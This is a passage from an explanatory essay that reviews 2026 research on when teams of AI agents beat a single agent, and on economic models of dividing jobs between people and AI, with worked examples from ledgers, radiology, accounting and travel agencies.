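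Tran and Kiela also tested deliberately damaged questions. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. These results only partly support Anchan and Sen's explanation, because random words are a different problem from a context that has grown long through ordinary work.

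The equal token allowance matters when interpreting other results. For example, Anthropic's team of research agents outperformed a single agent but used far more tokens, so its lead doesn't show that a team uses a given budget better. A buyer who will pay for the additional tokens may still prefer the team.

### When another agent brings new information

Another proof in favour of a single agent appeared in an earlier version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026). According to Anchan and Sen, it showed that a team that receives no new information from outside can't outperform an ideal central decision maker that has all the team's information. The ideal decision maker has no limit on how much it can take in, but real models do, and the ledger's fresh agents gained their advantage because of that limit.

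The version of October 2026 divides the chance of a wrong decision into two parts:

chance of error = *V* + *e*

*V* is the error that remains even with the best possible use of the available information, and *e* is the additional error from using it badly. A reviewer who rereads the same reports can reduce only *e*, while one who opens the original records can also reduce *V*.

In an experiment with eight cases, Ao and colleagues had language models assign appointments using short reports about which providers were free. The first planner got five cases right. A second agent that reviewed the plan using the same reports also got five right, while one that could open the original records got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records. Eight cases is a small sample, but Ao and colleagues also calculated the best possible decision from the reports. The planner had already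 made that decision every time, so more discussion of the same reports could not have helped.

How much a handoff loses also depends on what the other agents report. Suppose a coordinator needs a slot when two providers are both free, out of 100 slots numbered 00 to 99. Each provider is free in only one slot and may send the coordinator one digit of its number. If both send the first digit and the digits match, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need to ask the providers ten yes-or-no questions to find out whether they share a slot. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the second, only one slot is possible, and two questions are enough. The reports are equally short and accurate in both cases. So two identical, unspecialised agents may need different instructions about what to report.

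### Teams that mostly repeat the work

Bohan Tang and colleagues proved that a team's advantage grows without limit as a task gets longer. But Anchan and Sen point out that in this proof, several agents attempt every step and a selector picks a right answer if there is one. Suppose one attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and three independent attempts with a perfect selector succeed 99.9%. Over 20 steps, the single agent finishes without an error 12% of the time and the team 98%. The team makes three times as many attempts, and its advantage comes from repeating each step, as in MAKER's voting, rather than from dividing the task.

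A fair comparison would therefore let the single model repeat its work too. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* by asking one model each question five times and taking the most common answer. They compared this method with six systems that automatically design or organise teams of agents. The tasks were science questions, hard mathematics, programming and research in a fixed collection of documents.

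The simple method usually did as well or better, often for less than a tenth of the cost. With GPT-5, for example, it answered 83.9% of the research questions correctly for $67. One automated system answered 67.6% correctly and cost $650, including the search for a good team design. The main exception was hard mathematics, where the best automated team raised GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 38.2% at 11 times the cost.

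Jwalapuram and colleagues examined how the systems worked and found little division of labour. In one, the GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Giving its agents roles such as physicist and chemist produced a score of 53.4%, compared with 54.4% when all of them had the same general role. Another system could invent complicated workflows, but half of its 14 final designs asked the same thing three times and combined the answers. These results concern automated designs and are limited evidence of what a well-divided team could do.

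Repeated attempts can also be a worse use of tokens than one longer attempt. In an example from Anchan and Sen, one attempt fails 16% of the time, and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%. A vote among many attempts would do better than that only if all the attempts shared fewer than half of the original failures.

### Where the task comes apart

To test whether dividing a task well would help, Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that splits easily. Each problem contains tables of share prices and the trades of two to six investors, with a question such as which investor could have reached a certain profit first. The calculations for one investor don't depend on those for another.

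An expert designed the team of AI agents by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list. For each investor, a second agent extracts the relevant prices and trades, and a third does the calculations using only that data. An ordinary program runs these steps for all investors at once and compares the results. With this team, GPT-5 scored 96.5% at a cost of $555, compared with 57.0% at $478 with repeated sampling. The best automatically designed team scored about 63%.

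Anchan and Sen attribute the gain to shorter contexts, but this isn't certain. Jwalapuram and colleagues' paper gives one estimate that the problems average only about 4,300 tokens, but elsewhere mentions more than 50,000. The expert's program also did the final comparison, which the single model had to do itself, and fixed the order of the work in advance. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen division helps, but it doesn't separate these causes. The gain also depended on a capable model. GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it made too many mistakes even on the small parts.

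Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, suggest a general rule for where to divide a task. They draw each step as a point and link two points if the later step needs something from the earlier one. A link is a bridge if removing it would leave two unconnected groups. In the dependency table for the bus report, only the mark that links the interview findings to the draft is a bridge. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting a subagent only at a bridge, and having it fetch earlier results as needed instead of receiving everything at the start.

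Their system, SAIGE, has to guess where the bridges are while the work is still going on. They compared it with a single agent and three other team systems on four tests. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Test | One agent | Other teams | SAIGE |
|---|--:|--:|--:|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole program) | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
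| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed much the same pattern. On research reports, SAIGE produced almost three times as much text as the single agent, so its small lead there may reflect the extra text. On the everyday tasks, it processed slightly less text in total and still scored 12 points higher, which is the study's best evidence for splitting tasks.

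The rule counts links and ignores how much has to pass along them, so it can't tell whether a short note will be enough.

The losses on programming agree with other evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues held the prompts, tools and computing budget constant and changed only how the agents coordinated. According to Anchan and Sen, an earlier paper by the same group found gains on some kinds of task and losses of up to 70% on sequential planning. Each decision in such planning changes the options for the next, so there are few good places for a handoff. But the formula the group fitted to predict when teams help explained only about 37% of the variation, so a simple rule is unlikely to settle every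 case.

Dependence between parts matters for training specialists too. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) compare training one agent to write a whole response with training a separate agent for each part, and calculate limits on how many examples each method needs. If the quality of each part can be judged alone, every example teaches all the agents at once, and the hardest part determines how many examples they need. If a part is only good when it fits the earlier ones, the number depends on the sum of the parts' difficulties. Anchan and Sen describe the resulting penalty as growing with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents would quadruple it.

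Developers can train the agents as if the parts were independent even when they aren't. Su and Wu show that this can still reduce the number of training examples needed, but the agents then learn to pursue a slightly different goal from the real one. For example, an agent that writes the council's cost section might learn to write a section that is excellent on its own but covers the wrong buses. The paper's limits on the number of examples are theoretical and were not measured in actual training.

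### If models stop losing track

The case for splitting long tasks would weaken if models could use a long context without making more mistakes. In the illustrative ledger with a new agent at every transaction, reducing the effect of context length on errors to a tenth moves the break-even point from 22 transactions to 202. But better models might also write better notes. If the errors added by each handoff fell to a tenth as well, the break-even point would return to 22, although both systems would make far fewer errors. The choice depends on the ratio of handoff errors to context-length errors, which progress in AI could raise or lower.

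Most of these experiments used models that are old or small by the standards of December 2026. The results with GPT-5.6 Luna show that splitting could still help a much newer model on some tasks, but they don't show how quickly its errors increase with context.

Even if an agent had a perfect memory, splitting a task could still reduce the amount of text to process. On ledgers of 100 transactions, the single agent processed about 2 million input tokens because it reread its whole history at every step, while the five-step agents processed about 200,000. Splitting can also save time when the parts are independent. If six investors' accounts take two minutes each, six agents working in parallel can finish in two minutes plus the time to combine the results, while one agent would take twelve. Splitting the ledger doesn't save time this way because each balance depends on the one before.

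A third reason for using several agents is that each can have only the access it needs, as with Drexler's services. A fraudulent email might then mislead the agent that reads a council's post without reaching the council's money. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do. They warn that standard protocols let agents exchange tasks but don't make it safe for one to rely on another.

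## Jobs shared between people and AI: which steps can be separated

A new AI agent can read its predecessor's note in seconds, but a person who checks or takes over an AI's work needs minutes or hours and must be paid. In 2026 several economists published models of how firms might divide a job between people and AI under these conditions. They agree that counting the tasks AI can do is a poor way to predict what will happen to a job, because the tasks depend on one another, but they disagree about how pay and the range of tasks in one job will change.

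### Checking only the last step

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist could ask AI to do each of the three middle steps separately and check every result. Or the data scientist could ask for the report, let the AI find and analyse the data itself, and check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of adjacent AI steps a chain.

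If AI gets the three steps right with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, it needs 1/(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃) attempts on average. If each request and check takes *t* minutes of the person's time, the chain takes

*T* = *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃)

Suppose AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, a check takes five minutes, and the person could do the middle step by hand in four:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Person's time |
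|---|---|--:|
| Check every step | 3 × 5/0.9 | 16.7 minutes |
| Do the middle step by hand, check the other two | 5/0.9 + 4 + 5/0.9 | 15.1 minutes |
| Check only the last step | 5/0.9³ | 6.9 minutes |

Considered alone, the middle step should go to the person, because checking the AI's attempts at it would take 5.6 minutes. But if the person does it, the chain is broken and they have to check the first step separately. Keeping the chain intact takes less time until AI's success rate on the middle step falls to about 41%, at which point the person is three times as fast as AI on that step. So giving each step to whoever does it better isn't always fastest.

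The order of the steps also affects whether AI saves time. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, four steps take 28 minutes by hand (if we read their time units as minutes). AI is fairly good at two of them, which take 8 minutes each by hand. It succeeds 70% of the time and each check takes 6 minutes, so using AI for one of these steps alone would take 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes on average. If the two steps alternate with steps that AI does badly, the person does everything because that is faster. If they are adjacent, AI can do both before a single check. Both must succeed, so this takes 6/0.7² = 12.2 minutes on average instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

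These results assume that failures are independent, that AI reruns the whole chain after a failure, that its attempts cost nothing, and that the person notices every failure. They also assume that a check takes the same time however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues point out that the effect would weaken but not disappear if longer chains took longer to check. In the three-step example, the chain remains the best arrangement until the final check takes 11 minutes.

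Missed faults are a bigger problem. If the person checks every step and misses one fault in ten, about 3% of finished reports contain a fault. A single check at the end may miss many more, because a report built on the wrong data can look convincing. If that check misses half of the faulty reports, nearly 16% of the reports that pass contain a fault.

Checking every move of MAKER's million-step puzzle was affordable because each check cost a fraction of a cent. When a person does the checking, adding a check can cost more than the AI work it would save.

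### Signs of chaining in real work

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two collections of workflows. The first, a US government database called O\*NET, lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations but doesn't give their order, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in order. The second, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, in an order that practitioners wrote down.

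The researchers used an Anthropic study of millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to find out which tasks people already gave to AI. That study covers O\*NET tasks, so they gave each business step the label of the most similar O\*NET task. They counted steps without a good match as work that AI didn't do. By these labels, AI did 13% of the O\*NET tasks and 4% of the business steps.

They tested three predictions:

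- **AI steps should come in runs.** The average run was 1.45 tasks long in O\*NET and 1.16 steps in the business processes. Both were longer than in shuffled versions of the same data, although most runs contained only one step.
- **A task should be more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do.** Across similar tasks in different occupations, an AI task immediately before or after raised the probability by 4–6 percentage points, after allowing for the type of occupation or task. Tasks two places away had almost no effect. The business processes offered too few similar steps for this test.
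- **Scattered AI-ready steps should lead to less use of AI.** In the business processes, an increase of one standard deviation in an index of scattering went with a decrease of 0.26–0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps that AI did. In O\*NET the decrease was 0.01–0.09 and not statistically significant.

All the O\*NET results share a weakness, which is that they rely on GPT-5-mini's guess at the order of tasks. The model may have put similar tasks side by side, such as two kinds of writing, and people may use AI for both simply because both are writing. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts and reached the same conclusions. Their method also recovered much of the order in workflows where the true order was known. They suggest that the third prediction failed in O\*NET because a guessed order is too imprecise. That is plausible, but the two collections also cover different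 kinds of work.

None of the data show whether people checked the intermediate results, so two adjacent AI tasks could be a chain or two requests that somebody checked separately. The results are consistent with chaining but don't establish that it happens, and Demirer and colleagues describe them as associations, not causal effects. The Anthropic study dates from early 2025, so chains may have become longer since.

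### When one bad task spoils the rest

In a chain, a failed step costs time, because the AI tries again until the result is right. In many jobs, though, a badly done task becomes part of the product. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In simplified form, the value of the product is

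*Y* = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is its value if every task is perfect and each *q* is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. This is the multiplication rule with qualities in place of probabilities. Ten tasks at 95% quality leave only 60% of the value. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

Improving one task is worth more when the others are done well. Raising a task's quality from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 8% of *B* when two other tasks are at 0.9, but only 2.5% when they are at 0.5.

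In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to this model. A worker has a fixed number of hours, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

For illustration, suppose a radiologist divides the day equally among sorting scans, writing up results and diagnosing hard cases. Let the quality of each task equal the share of the day it gets, and let a perfect day's work be worth $10,000. A machine can do either of the first two tasks at a quality of 0.6 and costs $1,500 a day for each:

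| Tasks automated | Share of the day for each remaining task | Value of the work | Value minus machine costs |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 0 | 1/3 | $370 | $370 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $1,500 | $0 |
| 2 | 1 | $3,600 | $600 |

Automating two tasks is better than automating none, but automating only one is worse. The second machine adds more value than the first because it frees more time for diagnosis. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may automate several tasks at once even if the technology improves gradually, and that workers' income can rise as long as some essential tasks still need them. They also think forecasts based on the average share of tasks AI can do will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

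The radiologist gains so much here because more time always improves the diagnosis. If a third of the day were already enough to diagnose well, the hospital might use the machines to employ fewer radiologists instead. Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that employment also depends on whether a cheaper or better service attracts more customers.

Demirer and colleagues keep the quality of the work constant and let the person's hours fall, while Gans and Goldfarb keep the hours constant and let quality rise. An employer can choose either, so the same technology could lead to fewer working hours in one hospital and better diagnoses in another.

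### Taking one task out of a job

Before a firm can give one task to AI, it has to separate that task from the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other. If separating the tasks is cheap, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over one task, the job becomes narrower, and employment may fall if lower prices don't attract many more customers. If separation is expensive, the job is a strong bundle, and AI helps the person without replacing them.

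Luis Garicano, who earlier modelled how firms pass rare problems to experts, describes three things that make separation expensive in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*:

- **Nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need.** A routine call about a fault may turn into a delicate complaint.
- **Doing one task improves another.** A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image.
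- **It is hard to say who caused a bad result.** If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, a client who suffers a loss still wants somebody to hold responsible.

A manager at a Chinese customer service firm told one of Garicano's co-authors that switching between AI and people would require too much coordination. Suppose a ten-minute call contains six routine minutes and four delicate ones, and the human agent needs two minutes to catch up each time AI hands over the call. Using AI for the routine parts saves four minutes of the agent's time if there is one handover, but no time if there are three.

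Travel agents' work was a weak bundle of tasks, because customers could easily book flights and hotels online. Employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents moved towards expensive, individually planned trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Accounting includes both kinds of job. US government forecasters expect the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6% over a decade, and the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5%. Garicano's explanation is that clerks mostly record transactions, while accountants also interpret the law for a particular client and take legal responsibility.

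### What happened to radiologists

*Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports that the number of radiologists has risen by 17% since 2016, the year the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace them. It also reports that their average salary in the United States rose from about $350,000 to $570,000 and that vacancy rates are close to a record. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a free program that could run on one ordinary graphics card, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017.

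Garicano attributes this to a strong bundle. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises his argument that radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. But Ben West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, points out that patients may not legally use AI in place of a radiologist. If the law forbids the split, the fact that hospitals haven't made it is weak evidence of how much they would lose by doing so.

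The two explanations overlap, since lawmakers may require a radiologist partly because they want somebody to be responsible. But they lead to different forecasts, because a legislature could remove the legal requirement in a day, while the benefit of having spoken to the patient would remain. The record shows that a program can outperform specialists at one task without putting them out of work, but not which jobs will be equally safe without legal protection.

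### Wider jobs or narrower ones

When AI starts to read scans, a hospital can reorganise the rest of the radiologist's job. In an example from Gans, the hospital could create one role for both advising other doctors and supervising the AI, or it could have a senior doctor do the advising and a specialist do the supervising.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) suggests that handoff costs are a reason to keep tasks in one job. A machine in the middle of a job tends to split it in two if the machine has standardised interfaces. For example, if the AI delivers a standard list of findings that any doctor can use, one person can prepare the scans and another can advise the surgeon. If using the machine well requires knowing the patient's history, automation can instead widen the job of the person who knows it. AI that only makes it easier to pass on context can also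 change the boundaries of jobs, even if it automates no task.

Radiology could split into more than two jobs. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) includes a scenario by a Dr. Agten, forecast from supply and demand, in which three groups divide the work. A few well-paid experts would take the hardest cases and oversee the AI, and others would do procedures that need hands, such as guiding a needle. A large remote workforce would check AI results for little more than a trainee's pay.

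Demirer and colleagues think AI could make jobs either wider or narrower. In their model a worker's wage is the sum of the skills the job requires, and the employer pays it even while the worker does easy tasks, as Babbage had noticed. Splitting the job avoids paying for idle skill but adds handoffs. The cost of each job is

(total skill) × (total time, including any handoff)

In their example, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. A handoff takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The first row of this table uses their numbers, and the other two show how different uses of AI could change the best arrangement:

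| | Three workers | One for tasks 1 and 2, one for task 3 | One worker |
|---|--:|--:|--:|
| Without AI | 18.5 | **18** | 30 |
| AI reduces the skill for task 1 from 3 to 1 | **10.5** | 11 | 20 |
| AI reduces both skill and time for task 3 from 2 to 0.25 | 14.6 | 14.1 | **13.8** |

In the second row, the long handoff after task 1 matters less because a less skilled, cheaper worker now does it. In the third row, task 3 has become too small to be worth hiring someone else to do.

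Some early evidence comes from the freelance market. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, compared job postings that involve AI with other postings. The AI postings asked for slightly more tasks on average, 3.35 compared with 3.19. On average, 8.4% of the task pairs in AI postings had been uncommon before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings.

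Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher, after allowing for the type of work and the month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the larger budgets probably reflect larger projects. This fits the idea that AI widens jobs, but the evidence is weak because the difference in the number of tasks is small and the study compares different kinds of project. In nearly all the uncommon pairs, clients had often requested both tasks before generative AI, but seldom together. The largest group pairs an AI task with a traditional one, such as making an AI-generated video and editing it. Chin and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused clients to recombine traditional tasks.

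### Three forecasts for the same wage

Suppose a job combines routine bookkeeping, which requires a skill of 1, with tax advice, which requires a skill of 3. If AI takes over the bookkeeping, the wage falls from 4 to 3 in Demirer and colleagues' model, where it is the sum of the skills, but stays at 3 in Gans's bundling model, where it depends on the most expert task.

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Gans describes, expect wages to rise when AI takes over the routine part of a job. Fewer people qualify for the expert work that remains, so those who do can earn more, although employment may fall. If AI took over the expert work instead, more people could do the job, and employment might rise while wages fell.

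Travel agencies fit Autor and Thompson's forecast best, since employment fell while relative earnings rose. But the survivors also moved into a more expensive part of the market, and the lowest-paid agents may have left first. Either change could have raised average earnings, and one trade isn't enough to show whether the forecast is right.

Garicano and his co-authors focus more on who receives the revenue. In a strong bundle, the worker keeps the larger share because the customer still buys the whole service from a person. According to Markus' Academy, Garicano therefore sees unbundling, rather than automation itself, as the real threat to workers. If coordinating with AI becomes cheap, only "shells of jobs" may remain, which more people can do for less money. For Gans and Goldfarb, workers can also earn more after automation, but only while they are needed for the remaining tasks.

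### When AI can do every step

Replacing a whole job may start late and then happen quickly. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models a medical report that consists of *n* tasks of varying difficulty. AI can help with a task at one level of ability, but needs an extra amount δ to do it alone. A report can go out without a person only when AI can do all its tasks alone. If AI's ability is *q*, then

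share of possible savings from help = Φ(*q*)

share of reports AI can do alone = Φ(*q* − δ)ⁿ

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* gives the formulas, and with five tasks and δ = 1 they produce these results:

| AI's ability | Share of savings from help | Reports AI can do alone |
|--:|--:|--:|
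| 1 | 84% | 3% |
| 2 | 98% | 42% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89% |

At the first level, a hospital already gets most of the savings from AI assistance, but people are still needed for 97% of reports. Two further improvements of the same size reverse this. The good years for radiologists are therefore also what we would expect if AI could not yet do the whole job.

Demirer and colleagues find similar jumps. In one of their two-step examples, raising the quality of AI from 0.70 to 0.92 reduces the time from 11.7 to 10.3 units, because the person still does the harder step. Raising it further to 0.98 reduces the time to 5.1 units, because AI can now chain both steps.

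British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* argues that the tasks in a job may stay bundled together even if AI is better at each one. This is a good reason not to hand tasks to AI one at a time. It is a weaker reason to expect people to keep their jobs if AI can take on the whole bundle, because the benefits of keeping tasks together don't depend on a person doing them. For example, an AI that had questioned a patient and read their record might interpret their scan better, just as a doctor might.

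The last check is harder to remove. If AI succeeds at each of the three steps 99% of the time, the chain takes 5.2 minutes of human time, almost all of it for one five-minute check. Demirer and colleagues' model always includes this check, so it can't describe a fully automated job. In practice, an employer could drop the check once it costs more than the mistakes it prevents, unless the law or a client requires somebody to sign.

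In Silicon Continent, Garicano writes that he thinks requirements for a human signature will last, because people can sue or dismiss a manager and no equivalent institutions exist for AI. But needing a person only to sign off protects fewer jobs than needing one for the whole bundle of tasks. If a radiologist used to spend 20 minutes on a report and now needs five to check it, the same number of reports requires a quarter as many radiologists.
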